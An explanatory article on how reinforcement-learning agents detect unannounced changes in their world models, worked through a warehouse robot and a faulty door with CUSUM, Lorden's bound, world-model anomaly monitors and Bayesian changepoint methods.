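# Should an agent trust its model of the world after an unannounced change?

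## How a dynamics model works and how it goes out of date

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Some agents also learn a dynamics model, which estimates what will happen next from the present situation and the agent's action. An agent can use this model to work out the likely results of a plan before acting on it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of the world in their minds. In 1990 Sutton implemented the idea in Dyna, a family of programs that learn a model from experience and plan with it at the same time. Developers usually call a dynamics model a world model when it is a neural network.

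A learned model describes the world as it was when the agent collected its experience. Motors wear, loads get heavier, or somebody moves a shelf, and often nobody tells the agent. It can then judge whether the model still holds only from its ordinary observations, which are noisy even when nothing has changed. Statisticians and control engineers have long studied how to detect a change and how far to trust a model in the meantime. The same questions now arise for learning robots and for software agents that run on language models.

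### Learning a model and planning with it

The usual mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state, s. The agent takes an action, a, the world moves to a next state, s′, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than earlier ones. Real agents seldom observe the state itself. They get sensor readings that depend on it, so they have to keep a probability distribution over the possible states.

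A warehouse robot carries parcels from the shelves to the packing hall, and its short route goes through a swing door. If it is in the state "in front of the closed door" and takes the action "push", the next state is either door open or door still closed. Suppose the robot has pushed the door 10,000 times and it opened 9,500 times, with no pattern in the failures. The simplest way to learn a model is to count outcomes, which here gives P(open | closed, push) = 0.95. Counting fails for a robot arm whose state is a list of joint angles and velocities, because exactly the same state almost never occurs twice. In that case, engineers train a neural network to predict the next state, adjusting it to reduce the prediction error, which is the difference between what the model predicted and what the agent observed.

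The robot can now plan its route. Say the short route takes 30 seconds if the door opens on the first push, each failed push adds 20 seconds, and the robot keeps pushing until the door opens. A longer route without doors always takes 45 seconds. If the door has a 95% chance of opening per push, the robot will average about 0.05 failed pushes a trip, so the short route should take about 31 seconds on average, and the robot should choose it.

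Larger problems need more computation but follow the same pattern, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) summarizes as learning an approximate model from data and then planning with it. For simulated control tasks, *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that generates many candidate action sequences and runs each one through the model, with each predicted state serving as the starting point for the next prediction. Each imagined sequence is called a rollout. The planner scores the rollouts, generates new candidates close to the best ones, and repeats. The agent carries out only the first few actions of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Each new plan starts from the latest observation, but the transition probabilities the planner uses stay the same unless the agent also keeps learning.

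### Agents without a model

An agent can also learn to act without a model. For each action in each situation, such a model-free agent stores only an estimate of the total reward that follows, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. A model-free robot at the shelves would store something like −31 for the short route and −45 for the long one, the negative of each route's time in seconds, and nothing about a door. This method takes little computation and works well while the world stays the same.

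Suppose the door develops an unnoticed fault overnight and now opens on only 50% of pushes. The average trip by the short route now includes one failed push and takes 50 seconds, so the long route is better. A robot with a model has to correct only one number, the probability that the door opens. Planning then gives it the right route from every starting point, including a loading bay it hasn't left from in weeks. The model-free robot has to make slow trips until it has updated its stored numbers enough, and its number for the loading bay stays wrong until it goes there.

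Neuroscientists treat this ability to apply new information from one place to decisions elsewhere as a sign that a rat or a person is using a model. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test for software. An agent learns a task with two end points, one worth 4 and the other 2. The value of the first then drops to 1 without any signal to the agent. From then on, the agent is confined to a small zone around that end point while it trains, and the experimenters measure how it would behave from starting points everywhere.

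MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer, three prominent agents with neural-network models, had all failed this test in earlier studies, partly because of the stored experience such agents train on. A large store still holds many records of the old reward after the change, while an agent with a small store soon forgets what it learned about the rest of the space. The designers had also aimed for fast learning on a single task that never changes. A model for such a task only needs to be accurate along the paths the agent usually takes, but after a change the best path may be somewhere else.

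### What counts as an unannounced change

An unannounced change is a change in how the world responds to actions that the agent can detect only through its ordinary observations. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) studies the simplest case, in which the transition probabilities stay constant until an unknown moment, the changepoint, then switch abruptly and stay constant again. The agent sees only its own states, actions and rewards. With several changepoints, the transition function is P₀ until time T₀, P₁ from then until T₁, and so on, in the notation of *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025). For the door, P₀(open | closed, push) is 0.95 and P₁(open | closed, push) is 0.50. Every other transition probability in the warehouse stays the same.

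*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt without retraining, orders changes by how hidden they are. At one end, the agent receives an explicit message about the change. More hidden changes become apparent only after several interactions, or produce observations that fit more than one explanation. Run and Ding point out that when a change is hidden, the agent must use the same record of experience to work out which conditions it is in and to choose its next action. For example, each push on a door is both an attempt to get through and evidence about the door.

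The speed of a change determines whether there is a changepoint to find. The overnight fault happened on a particular date. Rust in the hinge might instead make the door less reliable by half a percentage point a month, in which case the old model becomes wrong gradually and the agent has to keep updating its estimate. A door that swells every winter changes periodically, so last winter's experience is worth keeping for the next one. Run and Ding therefore do not treat old evidence as invalid merely because it is old.

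The fault in one door is a local change. If the building settled and jammed every door to the same degree, the change would be global, and the model's errors would multiply along a route. For a route with five doors, the old model would predict a 77% chance of passing all five at the first push, when the true chance would be 3%. A local change can still have wide consequences. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) points out that in the test with two end points, only one reward differs, but the best action changes in almost every state. A real change can also leave the agent's best choice the same. If the door's chance of opening had dropped to 60%, the short route would still average 43 seconds, and the robot would lose nothing by choosing it as before.

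Finally, changes differ in which part of the problem they affect. The faulty door alters the transitions. If the warehouse began to reward careful handling over speed, only the rewards would change. If the camera that reads the door's position slipped on its mount, only the observations would be wrong, although the robot might at first get exactly the readings that a jammed door produces. Run and Ding separately list changes in the action interface, where the same command now produces a different movement. Researchers have studied some of these changes far more than others. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, found that changes in transitions, rewards or both were the common cases, and it identified no method that let every element of the problem vary.

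### Randomness, lack of data, and change

Even before anything went wrong with the door, it failed on one push in twenty. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, stresses that no amount of data will reduce this kind of randomness in the world, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty from lack of data is called epistemic, and it shrinks as the robot collects more. After 20 pushes, the robot's estimate of the failure rate could easily be off by five percentage points; after 10,000, the likely error is about a fifth of a point.

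Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe a common way to estimate randomness and lack of data separately. Engineers train an ensemble of several neural networks, each on a different resampling of the same experience. They use the spread of outcomes each network predicts to estimate randomness, and the disagreement between networks to estimate the uncertainty caused by limited data. In theory, this disagreement vanishes as data accumulate without limit. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds another source of error, a model whose form cannot match the world however much data it gets.

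These measures can miss a change in the world entirely, because such a change is neither randomness nor a shortage of data in the ordinary sense. The morning after the fault, the robot still has its 10,000 recorded pushes, and the models in an ensemble trained on them will agree closely on 95%. The likely error calculated from those pushes is still a fifth of a percentage point, but the actual error is 45 points. More data make an estimate converge on the truth only if all the data come from the same world. Close agreement in the ensemble is good evidence that the agent has had plenty of similar experience, but not that the experience still applies.

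### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to keep a model that has failed. Suppose the robot keeps counting and gives every push it has ever made equal weight. After 1,000 pushes on the faulty door, its estimate has fallen only to 91%. The long route looks better only once the estimate falls below 57%, which would take about 53,000 more pushes. At a hundred pushes a day, the robot would take the wrong route for almost a year and a half, losing an average of five seconds per trip.

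The *JEPA-TTT* experiments measure the damage in more complex settings. Zhang and colleagues changed the transitions in eight ways across four simulated control tasks, keeping the goals and observations the same. In the cases they illustrate, the model that was not updated predicted a higher return for the plan that did worse. The planner's average score with that model was 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model kept learning from what the agent observed, the best score averaged 0.678. Planning tends to make such errors worse, because a search for the highest predicted return often finds a plan whose return the model overestimates. Frauenknecht and colleagues call this problem model exploitation. The short route after the fault is an example, since the model predicts that it takes 31 seconds when it actually takes 50.

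The opposite mistake is to discard a good model because of noise. If the robot judges a sound door by its last two pushes alone, sooner or later a push will fail and the next one will succeed. The robot then estimates the door's reliability at 50% and takes the long way round on the next trip. On average, this happens within about twenty trips. From then on the robot loses 14 seconds a trip, nearly three times what it would lose by trusting the faulty door. Because it has stopped pushing, it collects no evidence that could correct its estimate.

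A medium-length memory makes both mistakes less extreme but rules out neither. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict in robot arms. Picking up a load of unknown weight causes a lasting change and being knocked causes a passing one, but the first few readings may look alike. A model that adjusts quickly will treat the knock as permanent, while one that adjusts slowly will keep predicting the movements of an empty gripper after the arm picks up a load. The paper's model makes a fast correction that fades by half in about three steps and a slow one that persists. In simulation, its prediction errors were 16% to 34% lower than those of the strongest rival. This eases the conflict, but even a brief knock adds a little to the slow correction.

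Which mistake does more harm also depends on the size of the change. Yang compared an agent that kept all its old experience with one that discarded most of it, using a simulated walking robot. When gravity doubled, the agent that kept everything had an average return of 256 in the later part of the trial, compared with 459 for the one that discarded. Yang timed the discarding to the known moment of the change, so differences in how well the agents detected the change don't explain the gap. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept its experience did better. It recovered to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the other levelled off near 716, having discarded data that were still useful.

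## Detecting a change from prediction errors

One failed push is weak evidence that the door has changed, since a working door fails to open once in twenty pushes. Several failures close together are stronger evidence, and the warehouse robot needs a rule for when to conclude that the door has changed. The statistician E. S. Page published such a rule, now called the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), in 1954 for inspectors monitoring factory output. Engineers have since applied CUSUM and some loosely related methods to the prediction errors of learned dynamics models.

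### Page's cumulative-sum test

Before Page, factories used Walter Shewhart's control chart, which raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that the chart is simple because it ignores all earlier measurements, which can also make it very slow to detect a small change. Page proposed adding up the evidence across measurements instead.

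The test needs two descriptions of the world, P₀ for before the change and P₁ for after. For the door, the probability that a push opens it is 0.95 under P₀ and 0.50 under P₁. The score for each push is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of its outcome under P₁ divided by the probability under P₀. A failed push is ten times as likely with the faulty door (0.50 against 0.05), so it scores ln 10, or +2.30. A successful push is about half as likely with the faulty door (0.50 against 0.95), so it scores −0.64.

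The robot keeps a running total, W, and updates it after each push:

W ← max(0, W + score)

It raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold, say 4.6. If W is at zero and a push fails, W rises to 2.30, and four successes in a row then bring it back to zero. A second failure right after the first would instead take W to 4.61 and set off the alarm. Three failures within five pushes, in any order, also set it off.

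Without the reset at zero, the test would be very slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. A sound door scores −0.49 per push on average, so the robot's 10,000 old pushes would have left the total near −4,900. A faulty door scores +0.83 on average, so the total would take about 6,000 more pushes to climb back to zero. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) writes W in two equivalent ways, either as the recursion above or as the largest total obtainable by starting the sum at any past observation. The robot doesn't know when the door broke, so it uses the starting point most favourable to a change, and with the recursion it can do this by remembering only the current value of W.

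### False alarms against delay

With the threshold at 4.6, a sound door sets off a false alarm about once in 370 pushes on average. After the real fault, the alarm takes 5.3 pushes on average if W starts from zero. The robot in the previous section, which gave all its experience equal weight, needed some 53,000 pushes before it changed its route. A different threshold changes both figures:

| Alarm threshold | Average pushes between false alarms | Average pushes to catch the fault |
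|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 4.6 | 370 | 5.3 |
| 6.9 | 4,800 | 8.4 |

At a threshold of 2.3, a single failure sets off the alarm, so the test amounts to Shewhart's chart. Raising the threshold from 4.6 to 6.9 makes false alarms thirteen times rarer but delays detection by about three more pushes. At a hundred pushes a day, false alarms would come every seven weeks instead of twice a week.

The higher threshold is clearly better for this robot. Three extra pushes at a faulty door amount to about a trip and a half, and each such trip takes five seconds longer than the long route. A false alarm that sends the robot the long way round adds 14 seconds to every trip until something corrects it. The trade-off would be different for a machine that could hurt somebody in those three pushes.

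The exchange rate in the table follows from a classical result. Gary Lorden was a Caltech mathematician whose early work on the problem grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. In 1971 he proposed judging a detector by its worst case, taken over every possible changepoint and every possible history before it. The designer fixes the average time between false alarms, γ, and asks for the shortest worst-case delay. When γ is large, the best possible delay is approximately

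delay ≈ ln γ / D(P₁‖P₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the new behaviour is from the old. It equals the average score per observation after the change, which for the door is 0.83. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and that limiting false alarms to one in γ observations requires ln γ units, so detection takes about ln γ / D observations. Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves this delay as γ grows, and George Moustakides later proved that no test does better than CUSUM on Lorden's criterion for any γ.

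The formula is only an approximation for short runs. With γ at 370, it gives 7.1 pushes for the door instead of 5.3. It does correctly give the number of pushes that extra caution adds. Raising γ from 370 to 4,800 should add 3.1 pushes, which matches the table.

The divergence usually matters more than the threshold. If the door's chance of opening had fallen only from 95% to 90%, D would be 0.021, and the delay for the same rate of false alarms would be about forty times as long. In a similar example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of the readings shifts by a tenth of their standard deviation. The shift is invisible on a plot, and a related method takes around 500 readings to find it. At the other extreme, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* looks for when a language model begins to make things up, using 33 measurements per token (a word or part of a word). D is about 3.5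 there, so the bound on the delay is only 1.3 tokens if one false alarm is allowed per hundred tokens.

These guarantees assume that successive observations are independent and that the designer knows both P₀ and P₁. The second assumption is harder to meet, because an agent facing an unannounced change rarely knows what the new world will be like. The scores above suit a door whose success rate drops to 50%. If the rate drops only to 90%, the average score is −0.35 per push, so W keeps falling back to zero and only a chance run of failures can set off the alarm. The average score turns positive only when more than 22% of pushes fail. The rusting door, whose success rate falls by half a percentage point a month, would take almost three years to reach that failure rate.

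### From factory inspection to learning agents

A dynamics model already gives an agent one of the two descriptions, P₀, for every state and action. If the world has changed before and the agent kept its earlier models, those models can provide candidates for P₁. The agent in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) kept several models of a small world with discrete states, tracked how well each was predicting, and created a new one whenever none predicted well enough.

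*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) replaced the informal measure of prediction quality with CUSUM and applied the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. The agent learns a separate dynamics model and policy for each regime it meets. After every step, it compares the probability each stored model gave to the observed next state and reward with the probability the current model gave. It keeps a running total of this comparison for each stored model, resetting the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, as Page did. The agent switches to a stored model when that model's total passes the threshold.

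Another total covers contexts the agent has never met. The probabilities for such a context are unknown, so Alegre and colleagues substitute a model whose prediction always misses the observation by a fixed number of standard deviations, δ. If only one quantity is measured, this total grows when the current model misses by more than δ and shrinks when it misses by less. The designer therefore no longer has to guess what the change will look like, but still has to choose the smallest change worth detecting.

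They tested the agent on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A joint would fail or reverse, a headwind would start, or the target speed would change. The threshold was 100, which by Lorden's guarantee allows at most about one false alarm in 10⁴³ steps. The totals still crossed it within a few steps of a change, so each step must have supplied tens of units of evidence, compared with 0.83 for a push on the door. A robot's joints and velocities provide many readings at once, and a well-trained model predicts most of them closely. When an earlier context came back, the agent recognized it and reused the old policy. In a test where the context changed every 25 steps, its total reward stayed close to that of an agent that was told of every change.

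The agent never created a separate model for the headwind. It kept using the default model because the wind barely changed the transitions, and it lost little reward as a result. An unlimited search for differences would have been harmful in this case.

The figure of 10⁴³ overstates the guarantee in practice, because the guarantee holds for known probabilities and the agent has only estimates. Alegre and colleagues therefore suspend the test while the agent learns each new context, and use disagreement within an ensemble of models to judge when it has enough data. They note that some such pause is unavoidable, because if the world can change arbitrarily fast, some sequence of changes will defeat any given method.

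### Monitors built on world models

More recent monitors use large world models and simpler tests. Dreamer, the agent mentioned earlier, trains its policy on imagined rollouts, and engineers usually discard its world model after training. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept the world model of a later version, DreamerV3, running. At every step it predicted the next 16 steps. Once those steps had passed, the researchers averaged the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, separately for observations and rewards.

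The prediction error rose after large changes. When gravity increased by 50%, a simulated walker dropped to its knees, and the error climbed with each further fall. When the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow tripled, the smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. After a broomstick hit a real 600-gram quadcopter, the error peaked, then returned to its earlier level once the drone had steadied itself.

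The arm experiment also shows why one fixed limit on the error is risky. Before the fault, the error had reached about 1.5 while the arm was finding and picking up its ball, so any limit low enough to catch the broken elbow would have set off a false alarm during the pickup. Some of the other changes Domberg and Schildbach tried could not be told apart from noise in the overall error, although individual readings often showed them clearly. A local fault strongly affects only a few readings, and averaging over all the readings dilutes its effect.

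*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses prediction errors to trigger retraining. The system tracks a moving average and standard deviation for the observation error and the reward error, and treats a deviation of more than three standard deviations in either error as a change. The agent then resumes training, using only data collected after the change is detected. A simulated four-legged robot whose right hind leg had lost two thirds of its speed walked steadily again after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes. In one failed run, the training measures never settled and the system ended the attempt.

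In the most instructive test, researchers pulled socks over the rear wheels of a real model car, which made it slide in corners and cut its reward by about 20%. The average observation error hardly changed, even though the error for the car's turning speed had a large peak. The reward error was a useful second signal here, but by the time the reward falls, the agent is already doing badly.

A three-standard-deviation rule resembles Shewhart's chart. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, it would raise a false alarm once in 370 readings, the same as for the door at a threshold of 4.6. At the car's 20 readings a second, that would be about every 18 seconds. Real errors are neither independent nor normal, so the true interval could be much longer or shorter. The rule is also slow to detect small changes. If the average reading shifts by one standard deviation, only one reading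 in 44 passes the limit, whereas by Lorden's formula a CUSUM designed for that shift would detect it after about 12 readings. And because the average and standard deviation keep moving, a slow enough change raises the baseline along with the error.

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector that doesn't need a hand-set limit. It works with a Dreamer-type model, which compresses each image into a compact code. The model predicts the code from memory before the image arrives, then produces a second version using both memory and the image. The divergence between the two is the model's surprise. To set the limit, the detector blanks the model's memory and measures how much closer the code gets to that second version with the image than without it. If the surprise exceeds this gain, the detector reports a change.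 It recalculates the limit from the model at every step, so there is nothing to tune.

In tests on Atari games, simulated robots and a small grid world, the new detector's false-positive rate never exceeded 1%. The main alternative, which applies CUSUM separately to each measured feature of the observation, had rates between 17% and 43% on four Atari games, perhaps partly because every extra feature adds another chance of a false alarm. In Freeway, a game where the player crosses a road, the new detector detected the change almost immediately when the cars became invisible. In another game, it took 53 steps on average to detect that a boxer had lost the use of one arm.

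The new detector has no threshold to adjust, but it still trades detection speed against false alarms. On a simulated pole-balancing task, it took 52 steps to catch small disturbances, while the rival took about 6. The rival's false-positive rate on that task was as high as 68%, so a user might well prefer the slower detector, but the user can't adjust it to get a balance between the two. In a follow-up, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's surprise for a different purpose, to reduce the effect of noisy inputs on the agent.

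An agent's predictions can also fail because it lacks experience, even when nothing has changed. In the grid world, an agent had learned to walk from the left side of a door to a goal on the right, and had almost never looked back. When it later saw the door from behind, the detector reported a change, although the door had always looked like that. When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent from both sides, the detector's accuracy in this test rose from 49% to 91%. Such detectors also miss changes in places the agent never visits, because the agent has no observations there to compare with its predictions.

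### Gradual drift

Nearly all of these tests used sudden changes. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) asked how fast a gradual change must be to be detectable from an agent's prediction errors. Hong trained agents to move four simulated bodies, which were Half-Cheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. A separate neural network then learned from the trained agent's behaviour to predict each body's next state. Hong measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and observed states.

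Each trial lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong began adding an offset to the velocity readings, so this was drift in the sensors and not in the world's response to actions. In the linear version the offset was εt, where t is the number of steps since the drift began and ε is its intensity. In the periodic version it was ε sin(2π × 0.01t), which swings up and down once every 100 steps. Hong tried 16 intensities from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 trials for each condition, and three families of detectors:

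- one smoothed the error and raised the alarm when it stayed several standard deviations above its level before the drift
- one watched for a rise in the error's variance over 50 steps
- one compared recent errors with the 95th or 99th percentile of those from before the drift

With linear drift, the share of trials in which a detector fired went from almost none to almost all over a narrow range of intensities. For the first family of detectors, this threshold lay between 0.0003 and 0.004 for Half-Cheetah, depending on the settings, and between 0.007 and 0.012 for Hopper. A more accurate model did not lower it. Hopper's model had the smallest ordinary error of the four and the highest threshold, and networks of three sizes gave nearly the same results. Hong attributes this to the detectors measuring errors relative to their normal spread, so a better model reduces both the errors and the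 spread. Bodies differ in how strongly a given drift disturbs the predictions, and Hong found no way to calculate that from the normal errors alone.

Hong describes drift below the threshold as absorbed into normal variation, but the threshold may partly mark the slowest drift that grows large enough to detect before the trial ends. A linear offset grows by ε each step, so after 700 steps it reaches 0.21 at an intensity of 0.0003 and 2.8 at 0.004. A drift too slow to trigger a detector in 700 steps might well trigger it in 7,000, since the detectors compare the error with a baseline fixed before the drift.

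No detector reliably caught the periodic drift, on any body or at any intensity. Hong concludes that monitoring prediction errors cannot detect such drift, even in principle. He argues that upward and downward offsets cancel over each cycle, so the error contains no trace of the drift, and that the world model absorbs the oscillation into its predictions.

Neither part of this explanation fits the experiment well. The errors are squared, so offsets of +0.3 and −0.3 both tend to increase them and can't cancel. If the ordinary error averages zero and is unrelated to the offset, the mean squared error rises by the mean square of the offset's contribution to the error. The model also couldn't have adapted to the drift, because it was trained on normal behaviour before the drift started and Hong describes no further training during the trials.

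The comparison between the two kinds of drift is also uneven. At the same ε, the periodic offset never exceeds ε, while the linear offset reaches 700ε by the end of the trial. Averaged over the drifting part of a trial, the squared linear offset is more than 300,000 times the squared periodic offset. Hong compares the two at an intensity of 0.01 on Half-Cheetah, where linear drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its normal level and periodic drift left it at 0.8 times. By the end of that trial, the linear offset was 7 and the periodic one was still swinging between −0.01 and 0.01, so the difference in size alone could explain most of the contrast.

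Size does not fully explain why the detectors missed the periodic drift. The strongest periodic drift reached 0.5. At the intensities where detectors began to catch linear drift on Ant, that drift would reach between 0.07 and 0.7 by the end of a trial, so some detectors might have been expected to respond to 0.5. The offset may largely cancel because it affects both the reading the model predicts from and the reading it predicts. If the model predicts that velocities will stay about the same from one step to the next, only the change in the offset between two steps appears as an error. For the strongest periodic drift, this change is at most 0.03, or 0.001 when squared, which is below the normal error of all four models. A linear drift would go undetected in the same way until it gave the model velocities far outside its training data, where its predictions break down. This conjecture could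 easily be tested by increasing a linear drift to a given size, holding it there, and comparing it with a periodic drift of the same size.

The Walker2d results are also puzzling. Its detectors fired in 12% to 44% of trials with almost no drift, yet Hong reports detection rates indistinguishable from zero under periodic drift. Detectors with so many false alarms should sometimes have fired under periodic drift too, unless Hong corrected these rates for false alarms or the periodic trials differed in some other way. Until somebody repeats the experiment with offsets of matching size, it supports only the narrower conclusion that this kind of monitor can miss small oscillations in a sensor.

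Hong also tried CUSUM, and it gave false alarms in more than 95% of trials without drift. He concludes that classical tests are fundamentally unsuited to a world model's errors, because those errors rise and fall with what the body is doing. The errors do vary this way, as they did when the robot arm picked up the ball, but Alegre and colleagues successfully ran a CUSUM-based test on Half-Cheetah. Their networks predicted a spread as well as an average for each state and action, so a large error had little effect on the test where the model expected large errors. Hong's network gave only a single prediction. His false alarms seem to come from applying CUSUM to raw errors, when Page's score is calculated from probabilities.

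The result most directly relevant to safety is that Hopper often fell over before any detector fired. At an intensity of 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector fired. Hong calls this collapse before awareness. Hopper is unsteady to begin with and fell in about half the trials even with almost no drift, but with drift it fell in over 99% of trials at nearly every intensity. Because the detectors typically needed about 50 steps of data, only very strong drift produced errors large enough to set off an alarm before the fall.

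A faster detector would help, but Lorden's formula limits how fast it can be. To raise an alarm within 25 steps while allowing one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the errors must provide about 0.37 units of evidence per step. A drift that starts from zero provides almost none in its first steps. Hong recommends that a person or system outside the agent also monitor fragile machines. The designer can also accept more false alarms. This is reasonable if the response to an alarm is minor, such as slowing down for a moment, but much less so if the agent throws away its model.

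## Weighing the model against an anomaly with Bayes' rule

When CUSUM's total crosses its threshold, the robot gets only an alarm. A probability that the door has changed would be more useful, because the robot could plan differently on a slight suspicion than on near certainty. Bayes' rule supplies that probability and shows how much weight to give an anomaly, meaning an observation that was very unlikely under the dynamics model. The weight depends on how likely the observation was under that model, how likely it would be under the alternatives, and how often the world changes.

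### One, two and three failed pushes

With two hypotheses, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of a fault after a push = odds before it × P(outcome | faulty door) / P(outcome | sound door)

The fraction is the same likelihood ratio whose logarithm CUSUM adds up. Suppose the robot's prior, its starting probability that the door has developed its fault, is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A failed push is ten times as likely if the door is faulty, so one failure raises the odds to 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. A second failure raises them to 100 to 99, or about 50%, and a third to 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. With the travel times used so far, the long route becomes the better choice once the probability of a fault passes 74%, so the robot should change its route after three straight failures, but not after two.

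The first of these results surprises many people. A sound door fails only 5% of the time, yet after a failure the door is still 91% likely to be sound, because faults were even rarer than chance failures to begin with. Other priors give very different answers from the same pushes:

| Prior probability of a fault | After 1 failure | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
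| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

If the prior is a hundred times smaller, the robot needs two more failures to reach the same conclusion. The prior has to come from a source other than the pushes, such as the repair records of similar doors, because the robot can't tell from the pushes which row is right.

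The result depends as much on the alternatives the robot considers as on the prior. If the only fault it considers is a completely jammed door, a failure is twenty times as likely with the fault as without it, and two failures raise a 1% prior to 80%. If it considers only a slight fault that makes one push in ten fail, a failure is just twice as likely with the fault, and even three failures raise the probability only to 7.5%. An observation can also be very unlikely under the old model without being evidence against it. The exact time the door takes to swing open, measured to the millisecond, might have had a chance of one in a thousand, but if a faulty door would produce the same time just as often, the odds of a fault don't change. The robot's probabilities always add up to 100%, even if its hypotheses leave out the true explanation. For example, a slipped camera could also explain the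 failures, and would take some of the probability if the robot had included it.

### When the door could break at any time

A 1% prior applies to a single moment, such as the start of a shift. The door could break between any two pushes, and a robot that ignores this becomes far too confident that the door works. After 10,000 pushes on a sound door, it would take more than 2,000 failures in a row to return the odds to their starting value. CUSUM avoids the same problem by never letting its total fall below zero.

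*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the correct update for a world that switches between two conditions. It uses the hazard rate, H, which is the probability at each step that a changepoint occurs. Let p be the probability of a fault after the latest push. Before the next push, the robot replaces p with

p′ = (1 − H)p + H(1 − p)

and then applies Bayes' rule to the outcome as before. The first term covers a door that was already faulty and still is, and the second covers a sound door that has just broken. This version also assumes that a faulty door gets repaired as often as a sound one breaks.

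The correction limits how sure the robot can be that the door is sound, because p′ can never fall below H. With a hazard rate of one in 10,000, the odds in favour of a sound door never exceed 9,999 to 1, however long the door has worked properly. Four failures in a row always bring the probability of a fault to at least 50%.

The formula also gives the hazard rate that a 1% prior implies. During a long series of successful pushes, p′ settles at about 2.1 times H. It stays above H because a fault that began a push or two ago may not have caused a failure yet. A p′ of 1% therefore requires a hazard rate of about one in 210. At a hundred pushes a day, such a door would break about every two days. The bottom row of the table is probably more realistic for most doors.

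### Run lengths

So far the robot has needed to know in advance how a faulty door behaves. Adams and MacKay removed this requirement in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). One of their motivating examples was a robot navigating by old sensor data when a door may have been closed or furniture moved since. According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Fearnhead and Liu worked out the same calculation independently. The 2013 paper applies it to the rewards of an agent that must choose actions while it learns.

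The method tracks the run length, r, which is the number of observations since the last changepoint. Each possible run length is a hypothesis about which observations still apply. If r is 40, only the last 40 pushes describe the door as it is now. The robot doesn't know r, so it keeps a probability for every possible value.

After each observation, a run either continues, and r grows by one, or ends, and r returns to zero. Adams and MacKay calculate the joint probability of each run length and all the data so far. Let J(r) be this joint probability before the new observation, and let π(r) be the probability that the model fitted to the last r observations gave to what has just happened. By the ordinary rules for multiplying probabilities, the new values are:

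growth: J_new(r + 1) = J(r) × π(r) × (1 − H)

reset: J_new(0) = the sum over all r of J(r) × π(r) × H

The robot divides each value by the total to get probabilities. It then predicts the next observation by averaging the predictions made under each run length, weighted by those probabilities, so it never has to declare that a change has occurred.

For the door, each run length needs only a count. If a run contains s successes and f failures, and every success rate was equally plausible at its start, the predicted chance that the next push succeeds is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). A new run starts at 50%. Take H = 0.01, and begin at a moment when the robot gives 99% to the old run of 10,000 pushes and 1% to a run that is just starting. The next pushes all fail:

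| Failures in a row | Probability that the old run continues | Predicted chance that the next push succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 89% |
| 2 | 40% | 54% |
| 3 | 4% | 24% |

Counting all pushes equally would still give 95% after the third failure. The averaged prediction of 24% is too low for a door that opens half the time, because it depends almost entirely on three pushes that happened to fail. It will rise once some pushes succeed. If the push after the first failure had succeeded, the probability of the old run would have recovered from 90% to 95%. The robot loses nothing by briefly suspecting a change, because it keeps the old run's counts.

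With a constant hazard rate, the probability that r is zero always equals H, whatever the data. This is because both formulas treat the latest observation as part of the old run, so it can't favour one over the other. An alarm based only on r = 0 will therefore never go off, since evidence of a change appears as probability at short run lengths such as 1, 2 and 3.

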